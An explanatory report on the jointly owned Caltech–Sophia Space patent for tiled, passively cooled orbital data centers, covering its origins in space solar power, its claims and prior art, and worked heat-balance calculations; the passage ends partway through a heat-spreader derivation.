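# The Caltech and Sophia Space patent on passively cooled orbital data centers

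## What was announced, and why heat is hard to lose in orbit

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of satellites, whose main job is computing or storing data. On 14 July 2026 the US patent office issued patent number 12,679,564, "Space-Based Data Centers", for one such design. The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and Sophia Space, a startup in Pasadena, California, own the patent jointly. Sophia Space (2026) announced it on 30 July, along with a new research agreement between the company and Caltech. The design's basic unit is a flat tile with solar cells on the face towards the Sun, computer chips in the middle, and a radiator on the face turned away. The radiator is a surface that loses heat by emitting infrared light, and heat reaches it from the chips without a pump. Many tiles side by side would form one spacecraft, and many spacecraft would form a data center.

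Nobody has flown a tile. In November 2026 Sophia Space began an orbital trial of only its software on Kepler Communications satellites, and EconoTimes' *Sophia Space Begins In-Orbit Trial of Software on Kepler Satellites* reported that the company had released no performance results. The first tile is due to launch in 2027 on a satellite made by Apex, according to Aviation Week's *Sophia Space To Test Orbital Data Center Tech On Apex Sat*. The patent does not prove that the design works in orbit, because examiners judge whether an invention is new, useful, not obvious and properly described without building it or running it in a vacuum chamber.

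Interest in orbital data centers comes largely from power shortages and local opposition on the ground. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates technology and spending for Congress, cites a Department of Energy projection that data centers will account for up to 12 percent of US electrical demand by 2028. Seven in ten Americans oppose AI data centers in their own area, according to a Gallup poll cited in a note on the patent by the law firm Knobbe Martens. Data centers in orbit would have nearly constant sunlight and would avoid local opposition. Between January and April 2026, three US companies applied to the Federal Communications Commission for large constellations of data center satellites. At least one firm, Starcloud, has already run an Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip, in orbit and trained a small language model on it, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler.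 This shows that computing in space is possible on a small scale, but GAO's *Data Centers in Space* (2026) lists cooling among the things that nobody has yet proven for large data centers.

Some coverage of the patent says that data centers using its cooling system will launch in the early 2030s. Knobbe Martens repeats this date and credits the New York Times. The Times article, which appeared in Malaysia as The Star's *AI data centres in space?* (2026), attributes the date to Caltech and Sophia Space together ("they say") and to no named person. The news release, available in full in Pipeline's *New Patent for Space-Based Data Centers*, contains no launch date. SpaceNews' *Sophia Space claims $10 million in seed round* gave a less specific date in February 2026, when the company raised the money, saying the first data center would be operating "in the 2030s". The word "early" seems to have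 been added by the Times.

Leon Alkalai, the founder and chief technology officer of Sophia Space, gave GeekWire a rougher timetable in July: a test constellation of four to six satellites around 2029 and 2030, then larger numbers "in the new decade". In September the company agreed terms with SLI, a leasing venture, for $300 million to finance ten satellites (Boyle, 2026, *Sophia Space and SLI set the terms for a $300M deal*). These plans are consistent with a first launch in the early 2030s, though that date is a hope rather than a commitment. Alkalai told GeekWire in February that Sophia Space did not expect to compete with terrestrial data centers for the next 10 or 20 years. Until then, it plans to sell tiles for processing data where satellites collect it.

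### From beaming power to beaming data

The design grew out of an attempt to send solar power to Earth. In 2011 Donald Bren, a California property developer and Caltech trustee, approached Caltech's president about a research project after reading about the idea in *Popular Science*. Bren and his wife Brigitte made the first donation anonymously in 2013, and the total has since passed $100 million. The money funded the Space Solar Power Project. Caltech says the Brens will not benefit financially from the project. Its engineers planned spacecraft that would fold into packages of about a cubic metre and open in orbit into flat squares some 50 metres on a side, with solar cells covering one face and transmitters on the other to send the power down as microwaves.

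A prototype reached orbit in January 2023. On 3 March its transmitter array sent power across about a foot of open space to two receivers and lit two LEDs. On 22 May a receiver on a campus roof in Pasadena detected the beam from orbit, which Caltech described as a first in the field. The signal had the timing and frequency Caltech had predicted. The experiment showed that light, flexible transmitters could survive a launch and steer a beam, but it was a long way from delivering useful amounts of electricity.

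Rob DeMillo, the chief executive of Sophia Space, told the trade publication Payload that for power beaming, "the math said it would work, but the economics didn't quite work out." He said Alkalai then asked what would happen if they put a server on the structure instead. Payload's *Sophia Space Raises $10M for Build Orbital Data Center Tech* reports that the startup has reused intellectual property from the power-beaming work. The 60-metre square in the published patent application, *Space-Based Data Centers* (2025), closely resembles the flat solar spacecraft, with computers and radiators on its back in place of the microwave transmitters.

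Sending down data is also far easier than sending down power. A power beam is useful only if much of its energy arrives, which requires large antennas at both ends. An orbital data center uses its electricity in orbit and sends down only the results, over a link that needs just enough energy at the receiver to distinguish the signal from the noise.

The invention was developed at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which Caltech manages for NASA, under an internal program for high-risk ideas outside the laboratory's missions. Alkalai had worked there for 32 years before moving to startups in 2021. In June 2023, a few weeks after the roof receiver in Pasadena detected its signal, he founded Sophia Space to commercialize the invention, as a portfolio company of the venture studio Mandala Space Ventures. A provisional patent application, which secures an early filing date, was filed the same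 year, and the full application followed on 3 October 2024.

Alkalai says the research began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and that the rush for computing power that followed made the case for the work much stronger.

The patent lists seven inventors. John Brophy, Jonathan Sauder, Timothy McElrath and Douglas Sheldon work at JPL, and Don Hunter has retired from it. Sergio Pellegrino is a Caltech professor who co-directs the Space Solar Power Project and also holds a research post at JPL. Alkalai, the seventh, told GeekWire that all of them hold equity in Sophia Space and consult for it. This is ordinary for a university spin-off, but it matters when reading the coverage, because Brophy praised the architecture in the news release and Pellegrino spoke about the field to the New York Times. Their judgments about cost, schedule and market are harder to check than the physics, which anyone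 can verify.

Under the new agreement, Sophia Space will sponsor work by Pellegrino and Pellegrino's students on light structures that unfold to a large size and on the control of temperature and heat flow. The news release does not give the amount of funding. These subjects are a fair guide to what remains unfinished. The power-beaming prototype carried an unfolding structure about 6 feet (1.8 metres) on a side, while the application describes spacecraft 60 metres on a side, which is roughly a thousand times the area by this report's calculation.

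### Why heat is hard to lose in a vacuum

Alkalai says the decisive moment in the research came when the team calculated that a tile could balance the solar power it absorbs at the front, the power its chips need and the heat it can radiate from the back.

A chip computes by switching billions of tiny transistors on and off. Each switch moves a small electric charge through material that resists it, and the resistance turns electrical energy into heat. Nearly all the energy a chip uses becomes heat, because the chip does no mechanical work and its signals carry away a negligible amount. A chip that draws 100 watts therefore produces about 100 watts of heat. If that heat does not leave as fast as it is produced, the temperature climbs until the chip slows down, shuts off or fails.

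On the ground, air or water carries heat away from the chips. A fan blows room-temperature air across the hot metal, and more cool air replaces it as it warms. Large data centers use liquids to move the heat first, but it still ends up in the air or in evaporating water. If the chips run hotter than planned, the operator can push more air or water past them. A satellite has no surrounding air. Heat can travel through its solid parts, and a liquid can carry heat around inside it, but only radiation removes heat from the spacecraft.

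A vacuum is an excellent insulator, so a hot chip in orbit is hard to cool even though deep space is only about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. GAO says that space "does not cool computing hardware efficiently". A thermos flask keeps coffee hot because the gap between its walls is nearly empty, and manufacturers silver the walls to reduce radiation, the one way heat can still cross the gap. Radiation is likewise the only way the chip's heat can escape into space.

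The patent application lists "the cold heatsink of deep space" among the advantages of orbit. This is right in the narrow sense that a radiator facing deep space receives almost no heat back, but the cold surroundings don't make the radiator emit heat any faster.

The rate of emission follows the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

P = εσAT⁴

P is the power radiated, in watts. A is the area of the radiating surface in square metres, and T is its temperature in kelvin, a scale that starts at absolute zero (300 K is about 27 °C). σ (sigma) is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. ε (epsilon) is the emissivity, which measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter, from 0 to 1. Polished metal has a low emissivity, while good radiator coatings reach about 0.9.

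Own calculation, for one face of a one-metre square at 300 K with emissivity 0.9, ignoring any heat that arrives from outside:

P = 0.9 × (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) × 1 × 300⁴ ≈ 413 W

A square metre of surface at the temperature of a warm room radiates about as much heat as a small electric heater. Full sunlight near the Earth delivers about 1,361 watts to each square metre facing the Sun, more than three times as much.

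A designer can shed more heat by improving the radiator's coating, enlarging its area or running it hotter. A better coating helps little, since raising emissivity from 0.9 to a perfect 1 adds only 11 percent. A larger area means more mass to launch and more structure to unfold. Raising the temperature has the largest effect, because emission grows with the fourth power of absolute temperature. A 10 percent rise, from 300 K to 330 K (57 °C), increases cooling by 46 percent, to about 605 watts from the same square metre (own calculation). But heat flows only from hotter to colder, so the chip must always be warmer than its radiator. The chip's temperature limit therefore restricts how hot the radiator can run, which determines the minimum area needed.

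Angeris concluded that this does not rule out data centers in orbit. With solar panels that yield 150 watts per square metre and radiators at 330 K with near-perfect emissivity, the radiators would need to cover only about 22 percent of the area behind the panels. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the chips and the radiator as equally warm, and panels with a higher yield would need proportionally more radiator, but 22 percent leaves most of the back of the panel free. GAO's caution about the engineering still applies, because nobody has yet built and operated a cooling system of this kind at the size of a large data center.

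Much of that engineering involves moving heat from the chip to the radiator. A chip produces heat in an area a few centimetres across, while the radiator has to be wide, and warm over its whole width, to shed that heat. Active cooling moves the heat with powered machinery, usually a pump that drives liquid past the chips and through the radiator panels. Passive cooling uses no powered machinery. The simplest passive device is a heat spreader, a layer of highly conductive material that carries heat sideways. Heat pipes also count as passive, even though a fluid moves inside them, because the heat itself drives the flow. A heat pipe is a sealed tube in which a liquid boils at the hot end, travels as vapor to the cold end, condenses there and returns along a wick.

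The Stefan–Boltzmann law applies equally to passive and active systems, so it gives a passive radiator no advantage. Sophia Space hopes instead to do without the machinery that carries heat from the chips to the radiator. At an engineering conference in January 2026, DeMillo called thermal management the chief constraint on the architecture, and Aerospace America summarized the company's answer as turning heat removal into a matter of surface area. If the chips are spread thinly enough over a large sheet, each one has its own patch of radiator close by.

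The design also depends on the orbit. A typical satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half and spends roughly a third of that time in shadow, so it heats up and cools down about fifteen times a day and needs batteries for the dark periods. A dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit avoids most of this. The plane of a sun-synchronous orbit turns by about one degree a day, which keeps pace with the Earth's motion around the Sun and holds the angle to the sunlight nearly constant. In the dawn-dusk version, the satellite follows the line between day and night and stays in sunlight nearly all the time, apart from short eclipses in some seasons. The patent application calls for a sun-synchronous orbit between about 400 and 1,000 kilometres up and notes the low drag and low radiation at 800 kilometres. Sophia Space's founders specify the dawn-dusk orbit and credit it, together with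 the tile, with solving the cooling problem.

In such an orbit, a flat spacecraft can keep its solar cells facing the Sun and its radiators in permanent shade. But from 800 kilometres up, the Earth is a large, warm body off the spacecraft's edge, and some of its infrared light hits the radiators at an angle.

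## What the patent describes and what it claims

A patent's description explains the invention in enough detail for an engineer in the field to build it. Its claims, the numbered sentences at the end, define what the owners can stop other people from making, using or selling. A description often includes variations that no claim covers, so the description of how a tile works does not establish what Caltech and Sophia Space own.

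The applicants filed a provisional application, number 63/542,183, on 3 October 2023 under the title "Space Server Farms". The patent office doesn't examine provisional applications, and an applicant has one year to follow one with a full application. Caltech filed its full application on the last day of that period. The office published it on 3 April 2025 as US 20250108938 and granted the patent about fifteen months later.

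The claims discussed below are the twenty in the application as filed, because the granted claims were not available for comparison. The granted claims may be narrower, since applicants often narrow their claims during examination to get around earlier work the examiner has found. A reader commenting on Zimmerman's *Startup Sophia Space gets patent for technology that will shed heat* reported finding the granted text in the patent office's public search as US-12679564-B2. The reader's short summary (a sun-synchronous orbit, 1 megawatt of electrical power, solar cells that shade the computers behind them) agrees with the application's description but leaves out the claims.

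### The layers of a compute tile

Solar cells cover the sunlit face. *Space-Based Data Centers* gives their surface temperature as about 100 °C or more, and the next few layers are meant to keep that heat away from the chips.

The cells rest on a sheet of Kapton, a heat-resistant plastic film common on spacecraft. The sheet is 7 microns thick, roughly a tenth the width of a human hair. Below it is the thermal break, a gap that small flexible supports hold open, and then a second Kapton sheet of the same thickness. The application calls the gap an "air gap", but in orbit it would contain no air, so heat could conduct across it only through the supports.

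Heat can still cross the gap as infrared light, from the hot underside of the cells to the sheet opposite. The application allows for insulation in the gap, which would reduce this, but doesn't specify a reflective coating on either sheet. Another commenter on Zimmerman's post suggested making the surface that faces the cells highly reflective in the infrared. The gap also prevents the cells from using the radiator on the back, so they have to lose most of their heat from the sunlit face. This makes them run hotter and produce less electricity.

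The circuit board comes next, preferably a thin polymer film with conducting tracks, which can bend when the spacecraft folds up for launch. The alternative is rigid boards with hinges or flexible connectors. The board carries the processors and the power converters, which turn the solar cells' output into the voltages the processors need. All these parts lie side by side instead of being stacked, which keeps the tile thin.

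The application's worked example shows why this layout is plausible. It uses the Qualcomm AI 100, a processor for running AI models that performs up to 200 trillion operations per second, draws 25 watts and covers 51 square centimetres. Supplying 25 watts takes 817 square centimetres of solar cells, so the processor fills only about 6 percent of the area that powers it and has a patch of radiator sixteen times its own size directly behind it. The cells on a tile collect too little sunlight to power a dense cluster of chips, so each chip has plenty of radiator.

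A heat spreader carries heat from the 6 percent to the rest. It is a layer that touches each hot component, or its case or heatsink. The preferred material in the application is thermal pyrolytic graphite, a form of carbon with its atoms in parallel sheets. It conducts heat several times better than copper along the sheets, but poorly from one sheet to the next. Other options are heat pipes and microfluidics, which moves liquid through very fine channels. Microfluidic channels usually need a pump, so a tile that used them would probably count as actively cooled.

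The last layer is the radiator, which can be aluminum cladding or the outer surface of the spreader. The second option saves mass and removes a joint that heat would have to cross. Aluminum has low emissivity and would need paint or another treatment to raise it, but the application doesn't specify one. In the application, the spreader and radiator are flexible or divided into segments so that the tile can fold. Dividing them into segments works against their main purpose, because each gap interrupts the sideways flow of heat.

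### Support tiles and quads

A support tile has the same layers in the same order as a compute tile, and it collects power and loses heat in the same way. It differs only in its circuit board, which carries network switches, power converters and a battery, possibly a printed polymer one, instead of processors. The switches pass data between compute tiles, as the switch at the top of a server rack does between servers on the ground. The battery supplies power when something blocks the sunlight.

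The application also divides a tile into four quads, usually three for computing and one for support. In its example, a tile's solar cells produce 259 watts, or about 64 watts per quad. Conversion losses reduce this to 51 watts per quad, enough for two of the Qualcomm processors. Some versions include 100 watt-hours of storage. A tile with that much storage could run at 259 watts for about 23 minutes in the dark (own calculation, ignoring losses).

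Sophia Space's product differs from the design in the application in ways that affect the claims. GeekWire describes tiles with four processors each, not six, and Alkalai told the site that fiber-optic links are the only connection between them: "Only data is shared. No power, no thermal, no copper wires." In the application, a battery on a support tile can keep other tiles running. Sophia Space's tiles don't share power, so each TILE must carry its own battery or shut down whenever it passes through the Earth's shadow.

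### How to read claim 1

A product infringes a claim only if it contains every element of that claim. Klarquist's *Patent Defenses*, a law firm's guide to the case law, quotes a 1995 decision by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, which held that every element must be found in the accused product "exactly". A product with six of seven elements does not literally infringe. Long claims are therefore usually narrow, because each added element is another that a competitor can leave out.

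Adding features to a product does not avoid infringement of claim 1, because the claim uses the word "comprising", which in patent law means "including at least". Under the doctrine of equivalents, a court can also find infringement where a product replaces an element with something only trivially different, but the product must still have an equivalent for each missing element.

Claim 1 is the only independent claim in the application, meaning it does not depend on another claim. Its elements, in plain words, are as follows.

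| Element of claim 1 as filed | A design that lacks it |
|---|---|
| Two or more modules that communicate to form one data center | A single satellite of any size |
| A command system that adapts when the number of modules changes | A fixed group that cannot add or drop members |
| Tiles in a flat array, with solar cells on one surface and radiators on the other | A box-shaped satellite with separate solar and radiator wings |
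| Electronics spread sideways between the cells and the radiators | Computers in a central body |
| Power for each component from solar cells close to it | A satellite that pools its power and distributes it by cable |
| Heat from each component to the radiator panel beneath it | A coolant loop that serves a distant radiator |
| Some tiles with processors and memory, others with switches and energy storage | An array without separate support tiles |

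A conventional satellite with its computers in the middle and a pumped loop that carries heat to a large radiator lacks at least three of these elements. So does the tethered design in *Powering AI from Space, at Scale*, from mechanical engineers at the University of Pennsylvania. That design places the computing hardware along stems, with solar panels attached like leaves, so its chips do not sit between solar cells and radiators.

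Alkalai gave GeekWire a different reason, saying that the satellites planned by SpaceX and Starcloud raise no question of infringement because they don't appear designed to take advantage of passive cooling. His conclusion is probably right, but the word "passive" appears in none of the twenty claims, and claim 1 depends on where the heat goes, whether or not a pump moves it. A tile that pumped liquid through microfluidic channels under its chips could still meet claim 1 if the heat ended up in the panel beneath them. A satellite that used heat pipes to reach a radiator off to one side would fall outside the claim, even though its cooling would be passive.

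The last row of the table is the most open to dispute. Suppose a competitor builds an array of identical tiles, each with three compute quads and one support quad. The competitor could argue that the array has no support tiles. The owners could answer that the application uses "tile" and "quad" almost interchangeably, and point to a drawing that shows compute quads with much the same contents as a compute tile. A court would first have to decide what "tile" means.

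Sophia Space's early products also fall outside claim 1. The first test flight will carry one tile on one satellite, but the claim requires several tiles and several satellites. Aerospace America's *No fans needed* lists three planned product tiers: a single tile or small rack on a customer's spacecraft, an array of about 40 tiles flying close to the customer's spacecraft, and a data center of about 2,500 tiles. Even the data center would not meet the claim if it flew alone as a single module. The planned test constellation of four to six satellites would be the first to meet the claim, but only if it included both kinds of tile.

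The owners can sell products that don't match their claims. But a competitor could sell single tiles for processing data on other companies' satellites, the business Sophia Space intends to rely on for revenue for years, without directly infringing claim 1. The owners might still have a case if the competitor knew that its customers were assembling the tiles into a data center that met the claim. They may also have obtained broader wording during examination, and Alkalai says the company is building a larger patent portfolio.

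### What the dependent claims add

Claims 2 to 20 are dependent claims. Each one includes everything in the claim it refers to and adds a condition, so it covers less. Dependent claims are useful mainly as a fallback. If a court decides that claim 1 is invalid because somebody had the idea earlier, the added condition can keep a narrower claim valid.

The layers that matter most for cooling appear only in these narrower claims. Claim 2 adds a heat spreader that touches at least some of the components. Claims 3 and 4 specify graphite and heat pipes, and claims 5 and 6 require the spreader to be segmented or flexible so that the module can fold. Claim 8 adds the thermal break, which is mostly empty in claim 9 and filled mostly with insulation in claim 10. No claim mentions microfluidics.

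Claim 8 depends on claim 1, not claim 2, so no claim as filed requires both a thermal break and a heat spreader. The full stack of layers in the drawings is one way to build the invention, but the owners didn't claim it as a unit.

Most of the other dependent claims cover ordinary features of such a spacecraft: aluminum cladding, solar cells that all face the same way, thrusters, flexible circuit boards, batteries, and a flat, thin shape. Claim 20 is more specific and covers tiles grouped in sets of four, three for computing and one for support. A competitor could avoid this claim by choosing a different ratio.

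### Whose patent law applies in orbit

A US patent normally covers only what people make, use or sell in the United States, but Congress extended that coverage to orbit in 1990. Under the U.S. Code's *Inventions in outer space* (2020), anything made, used or sold on a space object under US jurisdiction or control counts as made, used or sold in the United States. The law excludes objects on another country's registry, with some exceptions for international agreements.

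Registration depends on who launches the satellite. Stevens and Hopfinger explain in an article for Sterne Kessler that a launching state can be the country that launches an object, the country that pays for the launch, or the country whose territory or facility hosts it. More than one country could therefore register a satellite that a foreign company launches from Florida. The article describes the United States as the only country that generally applies its patent law to its own objects in space. The patent could be hard to enforce against a rival that built its satellites abroad and registered them there, even if the rival copied the tile exactly.

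For this reason, Knobbe Martens advises inventors to write claims around things that companies build on Earth, such as individual modules before launch. Claim 1 only partly does this. It covers modules "configured to be deployed in space", which a factory in California could make. But it requires several modules with their tiles in a flat array, and a module folded for launch is not yet flat. A claim to one folded module would have been simpler to enforce against a manufacturer.

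### Server Sky and the question of novelty

The patent's title is much broader than its claims. In 2023, nobody could have patented the bare idea of a data center in space. A Space Review article about the company ConnectX mentioned earlier proposals to put servers in orbit for the energy and cooling, and gave the example of Server Sky, a project by the electrical engineer Keith Lofstrom.

In *Server Sky*, a paper for a symposium on amateur satellites, Lofstrom (2009) began with the losses in beaming solar power to Earth. A square metre of solar cells in orbit might produce 260 watts, but after transmission, conversion and data center cooling, perhaps 4 percent of that would reach the computers on the ground. Lofstrom proposed putting the computers in orbit with the solar cells and sending down only data. A decade or more later, the Caltech project made the same switch for much the same reason.

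Each of Lofstrom's satellites was a disk 20 centimetres across and a tenth of a millimetre thick, weighing 7 grams. A solar cell filled most of it, with chips around the edge. Separate zones of the cell powered separate chips, so damage to one zone would leave the others working. The disk cooled itself by radiation, and thousands of disks would work together by radio. *Version 6 Thinsat Details* (Lofstrom, 2015) describes a later design, with solar cells covering the front and the processors on the back under a coat of black carbon, which radiates heat well.

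A June 2013 post to a public mailing list for people who build computing clusters matches the patent even more closely. In *Server Sky*, Stewart (2013) imagined Lofstrom's satellites as a sandwich, with solar cells on the sunlit side, computing in the middle and a radiator on the back. Stewart also suggested splitting the satellite into two sheets with empty space between them, so that the cells could not heat the computers by conduction. The patent, whose provisional application came ten years later, has the same order of layers, including the thermal break.

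Stewart estimated that such a satellite would settle below room temperature. Lux (2013), replying in *Server Sky* from a JPL address, agreed in principle but pointed out that the radiator would sometimes face the warm Earth. Lux is not one of the patent's inventors, and nothing in the exchange suggests that the inventors had seen it. Under patent law, the earlier work matters if it was available to the public, even if the inventors never saw it.

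A single earlier document defeats a claim for lack of novelty only if it shows every element of the claim, and none of these does. Stewart's post is a few short paragraphs and describes no support tiles or command system. Lofstrom's disks fly separately in three-dimensional swarms about 100 metres on a side (Lofstrom, 2021, *Server Sky*), so they don't form a flat array. Each disk could count as a module without tiles or a tile without a module, but the claim requires both. The disks also have no counterpart to a support tile with batteries, and in the Earth's shadow they cool from about 300 K to 150 K or less.

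The heat spreader is a larger difference. Lofstrom (2013), in *Server Sky, thermal radiation*, described the disks as having "lousy lateral thermal conductivity" and planned to use this to repair radiation damage by heating the chips one segment at a time to 250 °C. A graphite layer would prevent this. Claims 2 to 4, which require a spreader, are therefore further from Server Sky than claim 1 is.

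Obviousness is a harder test for the owners, because a challenger can combine several documents if an engineer in the field would have had a reason to do so. Stewart's post describes the sandwich, and Lofstrom's papers describe local power and a network of many satellites. Two earlier patents by Pellegrino, which the application cites, describe large structures that fold for launch. Batteries and network switches are standard equipment. That leaves the combination of many tiles on one large spacecraft, with some tiles supporting the others. This combination looks new, but it is a modest step from the earlier work, and claim 1 as filed would be easier to challenge than the claims with a spreader.

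The examiner approved whatever wording the office granted. The references printed at the front of the patent would show whether Server Sky was among the documents considered. Anyone except the owners can ask the patent office to review the patent until 14 April 2027, nine months after the grant. A challenger in court would need stronger evidence, because juries must start by presuming that a patent is valid.

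Lofstrom wanted to avoid such disputes and, according to Dice's *Is It Time for Servers in Space?* (2013), planned to put Server Sky in the public domain because "a thicket of patents will slow it down and distort the results". Publishing the design prevented anyone else from later patenting the same thing, but not from patenting improvements.

### Ownership, government rights and licensing

Caltech and Sophia Space own the patent jointly, so under US law each can use or license it without the other's consent unless they have agreed otherwise. The announcement, as printed in Pipeline, doesn't include the terms of any agreement between them. Without an exclusive arrangement, a company that wanted a license could seek one from Caltech instead of Sophia Space.

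The application also states that NASA funded the work through JPL and that the US government "has certain rights in the invention". The usual terms come from the Bayh-Dole Act, a 1980 law that lets universities and companies keep inventions made with federal money. In return, the government can use the invention, or have contractors use it on its behalf, without paying royalties. The funding agency also has "march-in" rights to require licenses for others if, for example, the owners make no serious effort to put the invention to use. Sterne Kessler's *When the Cloud Leaves Earth* warns that the exact obligations depend on the type of funding.

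The government's royalty-free license could matter more than its march-in rights. Sophia Space lists national security as one source of demand for computing in orbit. On the usual terms, the Space Force could hire another manufacturer to build tiles to this patent, and the patent's owners couldn't block the work or collect a royalty. They would have to compete for it on price, experience and any know-how they have kept secret.

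Alkalai presents the patent mainly as something to license. "Why would somebody fight it? They could license it," he told GeekWire, and he expects the tile to become the standard design for orbital data centers. Zimmerman thought that selling the technology to others might become the company's main business. But Alkalai also says that the satellites SpaceX and Starcloud are planning don't need a license. The patent will earn money from companies like these only if they switch to a design close to the tile.

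They would have little reason to do that unless tiles performed better, and a patent establishes that an invention is legally new, not that it performs well. The application reports no tests of a tile. It estimates the temperature of the solar cells but gives no operating temperature for the chips or the radiator.

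## Calculating how hot a tile gets

The application contains enough numbers to estimate the temperatures it leaves out. The estimate has to settle how much heat the radiator sheds, how much more leaks through from the hot solar cells, how much warmer the chips run than the radiator, and what happens when conditions turn out worse than planned. The figures below are own calculations except where a source appears by name. Unless the text says otherwise, they describe a tile that has settled to a steady temperature, under these assumptions:

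| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Sunlight | 1,361 W/m², falling straight onto the cells |
| Share of that sunlight the front absorbs | 0.9 |
| Emissivity of each outer face | 0.9 |
| Orbit | Dawn-dusk, 800 km up |
| Infrared light leaving the Earth | 240 W/m² |
| Sunlight reflected by the Earth | Ignored |

### How much heat the radiator has to shed

A module in *Space-Based Data Centers* is 60 metres square and uses about 1 megawatt. Dividing 1,000,000 watts by 3,600 square metres gives 278 watts per square metre. All of it turns into heat behind the thermal break, whether a processor uses it or a power converter wastes it, so the radiator has to lose all of it. Rearranging the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the temperature at which one face can do that:

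T = (278 / (0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸))^¼ ≈ 272 K

This is about −1 °C. The chips share their heat with so much radiator that the radiator settles just below freezing.

The Earth warms it a little. A tile that faces the Sun in a dawn-dusk orbit has the Earth off its edge, and from 800 kilometres up the Earth's view factor is about 0.22. The view factor is the share of a surface's outlook that an object fills, counting what lies straight ahead more heavily than what lies off to the side. A surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well, so the radiator takes in 0.9 × 0.22 × 240, or about 47 watts per square metre:

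T = ((278 + 47) / (0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸))^¼ ≈ 282 K

The radiator now settles at about 9 °C.

People who do this calculation disagree about the view factor. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), an economic and technical study, describes cooling as more tractable than most people assume. In the forum discussion *Will we really put data centers in space*, a reader argued for a view factor of 0.5. By the reader's figures, a panel at 20 °C would emit 770 watts per square metre and absorb 248, for a net loss of 522 instead of the 633 in the original. The respondent accepted the correction about absorbing infrared but said the view factor would vary. The dispute matters less for a tile than it might seem, because a view factor of 0.5 would put the radiator at 22 °C.

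The view factor varies even for a tile that points perfectly at the Sun. The plane of a dawn-dusk orbit can tilt up to about 32 degrees from perpendicular to the Sun's rays, depending on the season. The back of a tile that keeps facing the Sun then points partly towards the Earth on one side of each orbit and partly away on the other. At the worst time of year, the view factor would swing between about 0.05 and 0.47, and the radiator's temperature between about 1 °C and 20 °C.

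The radiator's finish affects the tile's temperature far more than the Earth does. Bare aluminum has an emissivity of roughly 0.1, so an untreated radiator would have to reach about 200 °C to lose the same heat. Paint is one remedy, and Fraunhofer's *Efficiently Cooling Satellite Components in Space* (2026) describes a newer one, in which very short laser pulses roughen the metal until it radiates well.

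In the application's worked example, a 25-watt processor has 817 square centimetres of solar cells. That is 306 watts per square metre, which puts the radiator at 15 °C. Sophia Space's own product has a higher power density. Payload reports that each TILE is 1 square metre in area and that an array of about 2,500 would make 1 megawatt, which implies 400 watts per tile. At that power, the radiator would settle at about 33 °C.

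None of these temperatures is high for a radiator. In an essay on orbital computing, Li points out that raising a radiator from 300 K to 400 K cuts the area needed to about a third, which gives designers of satellites with separate radiators a reason to run them hotter. A tile's area is already fixed by its solar cells, so shrinking the radiator has no benefit, and the tile can use its whole back to radiate heat and run cool.

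### The sunlit face and the thermal break

Each square metre of the front absorbs about 1,225 watts of sunlight. The cells turn 278 of those watts into electricity, which leaves for the chips, and the Earth adds 47 watts of infrared. The remaining 994 watts can leave only as infrared from the front if the thermal break works perfectly:

T = (994 / (0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸))^¼ ≈ 374 K

That is about 100 °C, which matches the application's own figure for the cells.

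Without a thermal break, heat would flow freely from the cells to the radiator, and both faces would reach the same temperature. Together they would radiate away all 1,225 watts of absorbed sunlight, plus the Earth's infrared absorbed on both sides, at about 64 °C. The cells' efficiency doesn't affect this temperature, because the electricity they make turns back into heat inside the same tile.

The break therefore keeps the radiator about 55 degrees cooler and makes the cells about 36 degrees hotter. Silicon cells typically lose 0.3 to 0.4 percent of their output for each degree of warming, so the break would reduce a silicon tile's power by 11 to 14 percent. More expensive space cells lose less, but to produce the 400 watts implied for a TILE, they would have to convert 29 percent of the sunlight at nearly 90 °C. The best commercial space cells convert about 30 to 32 percent at room temperature,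 which leaves little room for losses.

An empty gap makes a poor thermal break unless its inner surfaces reflect infrared. The heat that radiates across a gap between two wide, parallel sheets is

q = σ(T₁⁴ − T₂⁴) / (1/ε₁ + 1/ε₂ − 1)

where q is in watts per square metre, T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures of the hot and cold sheets, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the emissivities of the surfaces that face each other. Take cells at 374 K and electronics at 282 K. If both inner surfaces have an emissivity of 0.8, which is ordinary for paint and many plastics, about 500 watts per square metre cross the gap. That is nearly twice the heat from the chips. With an emissivity of 0.05, typical of a film with a thin coating of aluminum, only about 19 watts get across. Coating just one of the two surfaces would cut the flow to about 37 watts.

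In practice the leak would warm the electronics and cool the cells until the flows balanced. The table gives the result for the 278-watt tile.

| Between the cells and the electronics | Heat that crosses, W/m² | Cells | Radiator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect break | 0 | 100 °C | 9 °C |
| A gap with reflective surfaces (0.05) | 18 | 99 °C | 13 °C |
| A gap with plain surfaces (0.8) | 200 | 80 °C | 45 °C |
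| No break at all | 335 | 64 °C | 64 °C |

The plain gap loses about two-thirds of the benefit. The application also specifies no coating for the Kapton sheets on either side of the gap, and they are thin enough to be partly transparent to infrared, so some heat from the cells would pass straight through them. This is easy to fix by insulating the gap with aluminum-coated plastic film, a standard spacecraft material. But the simplest version in the application, built exactly as described, would have a radiator at about 45 °C.

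The supports that hold the gap open also conduct heat. Plastic supports 5 millimetres tall covering 1 percent of the area would carry about 22 watts per square metre, slightly more than the radiation between reflective surfaces. Taller supports would conduct less, but Sophia Space's whole tile is only 1 centimetre thick, so the gap can't be much taller than 5 millimetres.

### From the chip to the edge of the radiator

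The radiator temperatures given so far are averages. A chip sits above one small part of the radiator, and its heat spreads outward only if the radiator is hotter under the chip than at the edge.

The size of the difference is easiest to work out for a round chip at the centre of a round patch of heat spreader. The chip has radius a and the patch has radius b. The chip produces P watts, and the patch radiates them evenly over its whole area. At any distance r from the centre, beyond the edge of the chip, the heat still travelling outward is whatever the area inside r has not yet radiated:

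Q = P(1 − r²/b²)

That heat passes through a ring with circumference 2πr and thickness t. The flow of heat through a material is proportional to its conductivity k and to how steeply the temperature falls:

Q = −2πr t k (dT/dr)

Setting the two equal and adding up the fall in temperature from the edge of the chip to the edge of the patch gives

ΔT = P/(2πkt) × [ln(b/a) − ½(1 − a²/b²)]

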